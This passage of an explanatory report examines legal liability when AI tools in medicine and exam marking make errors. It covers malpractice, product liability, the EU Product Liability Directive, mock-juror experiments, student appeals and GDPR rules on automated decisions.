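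| Ofqual-regulated qualifications | No separate duty under the sole-marker rule | The exam board must ensure that AI isn't the sole marker | The student's work, against the mark scheme |
| Texas school tests | That the software's scores agree with human scores | The state agency must send doubtful answers and a sample to people | Only about a quarter of the written answers |
| Utah prescription pilot | That the software refers unsuitable cases to a doctor | The state agency oversees the pilot | The first 250 renewals in each drug class, and cases the software refers |

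## Who answers for a wrong output that gets through?

Regulation mostly covers what people must do before they act on an output. After an error causes harm, a patient has to rely on malpractice and product liability law, and a student on reviews and appeals. Suppose the antibiotic tool recommends co-amoxiclav for the man with pneumonia, the doctor signs the prescription, and the penicillin in the drug puts him in intensive care. He could bring claims against the doctor, the hospital and the tool's maker, but he would have to prove something different against each.

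### The doctor and the hospital

To win a malpractice case in the United States or Germany, a patient must show that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused his injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). Here the argument would be about the breach, which depends on what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. Any careful doctor checks for an allergy before prescribing a penicillin, so following the software's recommendation is a poor excuse for not checking. Most legal experts think the professional remains responsible for the final decision when AI only advises, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*.

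The doctor would have a better defence if she could not have seen the error. Suppose instead that the tool recommends a full dose of levofloxacin because it has used last year's kidney result, which it displays as today's. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) has raised this kind of case. A careful doctor might have made the same mistake, so the patient could lose his claim against her even though the overdose injured him.

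He might then make a claim against the hospital. A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, but many doctors in US hospitals are independent contractors. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a hospital also has its own duties to patients, including providing safe and adequate equipment and enforcing policies that protect them. By analogy, a hospital could be negligent if it connected the tool to the wrong kidney result, never tested it on local patients, or ignored doctors' reports of the tool's mistakes.

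Courts have not yet settled how much testing and monitoring of AI a reasonable hospital must do. The Joint Commission's guidance is voluntary, but a patient's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what careful hospitals do. Hospitals are already worried. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, describing a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over responsibility for more autonomous tools.

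### The maker in American courts

Under US product liability law, the patient could claim that the software had a defective design or lacked adequate warnings. In its defence, the maker could argue that courts have often treated software as a service, not a product, and that makers of drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor.

A contract can also protect the maker from liability. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Leaving the decision to the doctor is also one of the conditions for avoiding regulation as a device.

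Avoiding regulation has a legal drawback. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that full premarket approval by the FDA blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety. Companies whose software never goes through that process can't use this defence.

Courts may be becoming more willing to treat AI as a product. In an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about a chatbot proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes *Winters v. OpenAI*, which applies product liability to a chatbot's medical advice and which a court has grouped with other ChatGPT cases in San Francisco. Neither case involves a doctor who reviewed the AI's advice. Experts cited in Bettelheim's *Doctors who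 disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) say precedents for clinical tools are still scarce.

### The maker under the new EU directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is more favourable to the patient. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they took reasonable care, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. An antibiotic tool that ignores recorded allergies would probably fail this test. It is much less clear whether a tool that is safer than most doctors is defective because it makes one rare mistake.

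Patients would struggle to prove what went wrong inside a language model. The directive therefore lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, in an understandable form where appropriate. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, once the patient shows that this is likely. The maker can then try to prove otherwise. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland doesn't allow this defence.

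The doctor's failure to notice the allergy wouldn't reduce the maker's liability to the patient, and a contract with the hospital couldn't remove that liability. A licence like the one in Alabama would therefore be a much weaker defence in Europe. The maker could still argue that its tool isn't defective, because it is safe when doctors check its output as instructed. But doctors miss many errors in experiments, so a court might reasonably expect the maker to design for imperfect checking.

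Makers may also argue that a recommendation is only information. In a 2021 case under the old directive, a reader was injured after an Austrian newspaper advised leaving grated horseradish on painful joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that wrong health advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes information as such. The patient would answer that a recommendation for penicillin is evidence of faulty software. That seems the better argument, but courts haven't had the chance to decide this under the new rules.

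All 27 member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are running late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany and the Netherlands were among those expected to finish in the autumn, so more states have probably finished since. But *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December.

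In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Courts there would apply the old law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows. Even where the new rules are in force, they apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December, so a tool already on sale may stay under the old rules until it has a substantial update.

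The directive doesn't cover the negligence of doctors and hospitals, which remains a matter for national law. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims easier when AI is involved, but withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing it back.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

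With so few real verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to imagine being jurors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a case in which chemotherapy harms a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI tool had recommended either the standard dose or five times as much, and the doctor had either followed the recommendation or given the other dose. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

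Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, not on juries. The table gives the average ratings from both studies, excluding participants who failed attention or comprehension checks.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
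|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Five times higher | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Five times higher | Five times higher | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Five times higher | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Whichever dose the doctor chose, all four groups on average rated the doctor as more reasonable when the AI had recommended that dose, though the difference was sometimes tiny. Among US adults, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 1.22 points in 2020 but only 0.42 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the samples may have differed.

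In the experiments, a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose was no safer legally than one who accepted it. This complicates legal scholars' earlier argument, described in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, that the "safest" way to use AI is to confirm what a doctor already planned, because the law protects doctors who follow standard care.

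Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a larger effect in a study of missed diagnoses with more than 1,300 participants. In the case they judged, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, 50% when AI had missed the bleed too, and 73% when AI had spotted it. Telling participants about AI's error rates made them more lenient toward the radiologist. When AI had also missed the bleed, for example, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third.

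Jurors also care how the doctor reached her answer. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a test with 282 participants in which AI correctly flagged a bleed, the radiologist wrongly overruled it, and the patient suffered the same injury in both versions of the case. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When she had read it first without AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The study can't separate the effect of answering first from that of looking twice, but it gives hospitals a legal reason to have doctors record their own answer before they see the AI's.

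Judgements like these could make doctors accept AI's advice whether or not it is good. Suppose AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist believes are clear, and five of them show a bleed. If she overrules all 100, the AI's warning will come up in any lawsuit over the five. If she orders more tests for everyone, 95 patients are tested unnecessarily, but she is unlikely to be sued for it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then bear the cost of the doctor's caution.

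Legal pressure to accept the AI's advice isn't always harmful, since clinicians in Kenya and elsewhere ignored a lot of good advice. But the pressure is the same when the advice is bad, because the doctor doesn't know whether it is good or bad. This pressure could weaken the human check that regulators rely on.

These experiments are only a rough guide to real trials. Participants read a short case alone, without hearing opposing experts or debating with other jurors. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. None of the experiments tested an error as obvious as prescribing penicillin to an allergic patient. Jurors might well blame a doctor who followed the AI in a case like that.

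### A wrong mark

Suppose an examiner approves a model's mark of 12 for the medical student's page on chest pain. The answer deserved 13, the pass mark, so the student wrongly fails. She is more likely to get her mark corrected than to be compensated. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the EU's no-fault liability covers injury to people but not lost money, so it wouldn't cover a lost year's salary. It does cover medically recognised psychological harm, but she would still have to show that the marking software was unsafe, not just inaccurate.

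Reviews and appeals have limits too. In England, a student who disputes an A-level mark normally asks her school to request a review. The reviewer corrects errors but has to leave the mark alone if an examiner could reasonably have given it. Universities usually let students complain about unfair procedure but not about academic judgement.

Courts also defer to academic judgement, but they assume that somebody exercised it. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), a case about a student dismissed from a medical programme, the US Supreme Court told judges to respect academic decisions unless those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". If an examiner had merely clicked to approve a model's mark, a student could argue that nobody had exercised professional judgement, though this argument seems to be untested in court.

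European data protection law gives the student further rights. In a case brought by a trainee accountant who had failed an exam, the Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are personal data, which the candidate can ask to see. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely solely on automated processing. The exceptions are explicit consent, contracts that make such a decision necessary and laws that authorise it. Where a school relies on consent or a contract, the student can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

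Having someone approve every mark doesn't necessarily exempt a school from Article 22. The court ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a model's mark might count as an automated decision if examiners almost always accept it. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated system used their data, and a formula alone isn't enough. A school that marks with a general language model might struggle to provide such an explanation. The UK relaxed its version of these rules in 2025, but people there can still contest significant automated decisions.

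Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark. He added that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). A reviewer can ask whether another examiner's judgement was reasonable, but that test is hard to apply to a model that can't reliably explain its mark. Running the model again won't help if it repeats its mistake, so the reviewer may have to mark the answer afresh.

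Fresh marking can be unfair to students who don't appeal. If examiners are on average more generous than the model, everyone who narrowly failed should appeal, and those who can't afford the fee will lose out.

These problems make AI marking more expensive, but appeals are still possible. Examiners should be able to prevent many disputes by re-marking answers near the pass mark before the results come out, and a successful appeal, like an audit, can prompt the board to look for the same fault in other scripts. But students have to know about an error before they can appeal, and applicants couldn't see the grades that Thalamus Cortex displayed.

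### Should the person who signs take the blame?

Bauckham (2026) argues in *Ofqual boss* that even a technically perfect marking system fails if people don't know who is responsible when something goes wrong. This is the main reason to hold the professional who signs responsible for the output. If the doctor, the hospital and the maker all blame one another, the patient may get neither an explanation nor compensation. The doctor is easy to identify, and knowing that she will have to answer for the output gives her a reason to check it.

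The best-known image for the opposing view comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who argued in 2019 that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to take over.

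Doctors who review AI are in a similar position if they lack the time or information to catch its errors. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, cited by Bettelheim, found that the public consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. In surveys mentioned in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, physicians more often blamed developers and institutions, though they have an obvious interest in doing so.

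The AMA holds that responsibility for an error should fall on whoever is best able to prevent it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a similar case in 1970 for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If doctors at one hospital use the antibiotic tool 50 times a day and spend an extra half-minute checking each recommendation, this takes about 150 hours a year. The maker can instead check once, for every hospital, whether the software reads the allergy field.

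Under both views, the doctor is responsible for the penicillin, because she could have checked the allergy record in seconds. If responsibility follows the power to prevent the error, the maker is also responsible for software that recommends penicillins to allergic patients. The views differ on the old kidney result. The doctor signed that prescription too, but probably only the hospital's staff could have discovered that the connection was sending old results.

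Holding the signer responsible is fair only if she can check the output properly. Makers would have to show the facts and sources behind each recommendation, and hospitals would have to give doctors enough time to check it and the authority to reject it. Doctors shouldn't sign anything they can't check. A doctor who followed this rule would check the laboratory system herself before every prescription, so the tool would save her little time.

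If responsibility follows the power to prevent errors, more of it falls on makers and hospitals. Makers would have to test their tools for dangerous errors, disclose the error rates and fix known faults. Hospitals would have to test each tool locally, record which version produced each output, limit how much each doctor has to review, and measure how many planted errors their doctors catch. Doctors would answer for the checks they were able to make and for reporting the mistakes they found.

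In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient. If the intended use of the antibiotic tool includes reviewing the basis for each recommendation, those laws shouldn't protect a doctor who never looked at the allergy record. The AMA also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to answer for a tool's harmful errors if they require doctors to use it. This seems fair in the case of the old kidney result, since a doctor who can't refuse a tool has even less power to prevent its mistakes.

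Holding the signer responsible for the wrong mark would mean blaming the examiner who approved 12. That would be fair if she had time to read the page against the mark scheme, but not if the board expected her to approve a mark every ten seconds. The board should answer for the workload and for choosing the software, and the software's maker for any failure to disclose that the model undermarks certain students. Students already appeal to the board, so they don't have to work out whether the examiner or the software was at fault.

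Medicine could do the same by making the hospital answer to the patient first, then letting it recover money from the maker. In England, patients already normally sue the hospital trust rather than the doctor it employs. This gives the patient somebody identifiable to hold responsible, without assuming that the doctor could have prevented every error. The hospital could still discipline a doctor who didn't look at the allergy record.

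This arrangement would be hard on small clinics, which can't easily pay for a serious injury or take a large technology company to court. Fear of that cost might stop them from adopting a tool that would help their patients. The AMA wants the law to require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and Tanner reports that Doctronic, the company renewing prescriptions in Utah, already has malpractice insurance. But some contracts require the customer to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's liability framework targets such clauses. Unless the law restricts these clauses, a clinic could still pay for an error that only the maker could have prevented.
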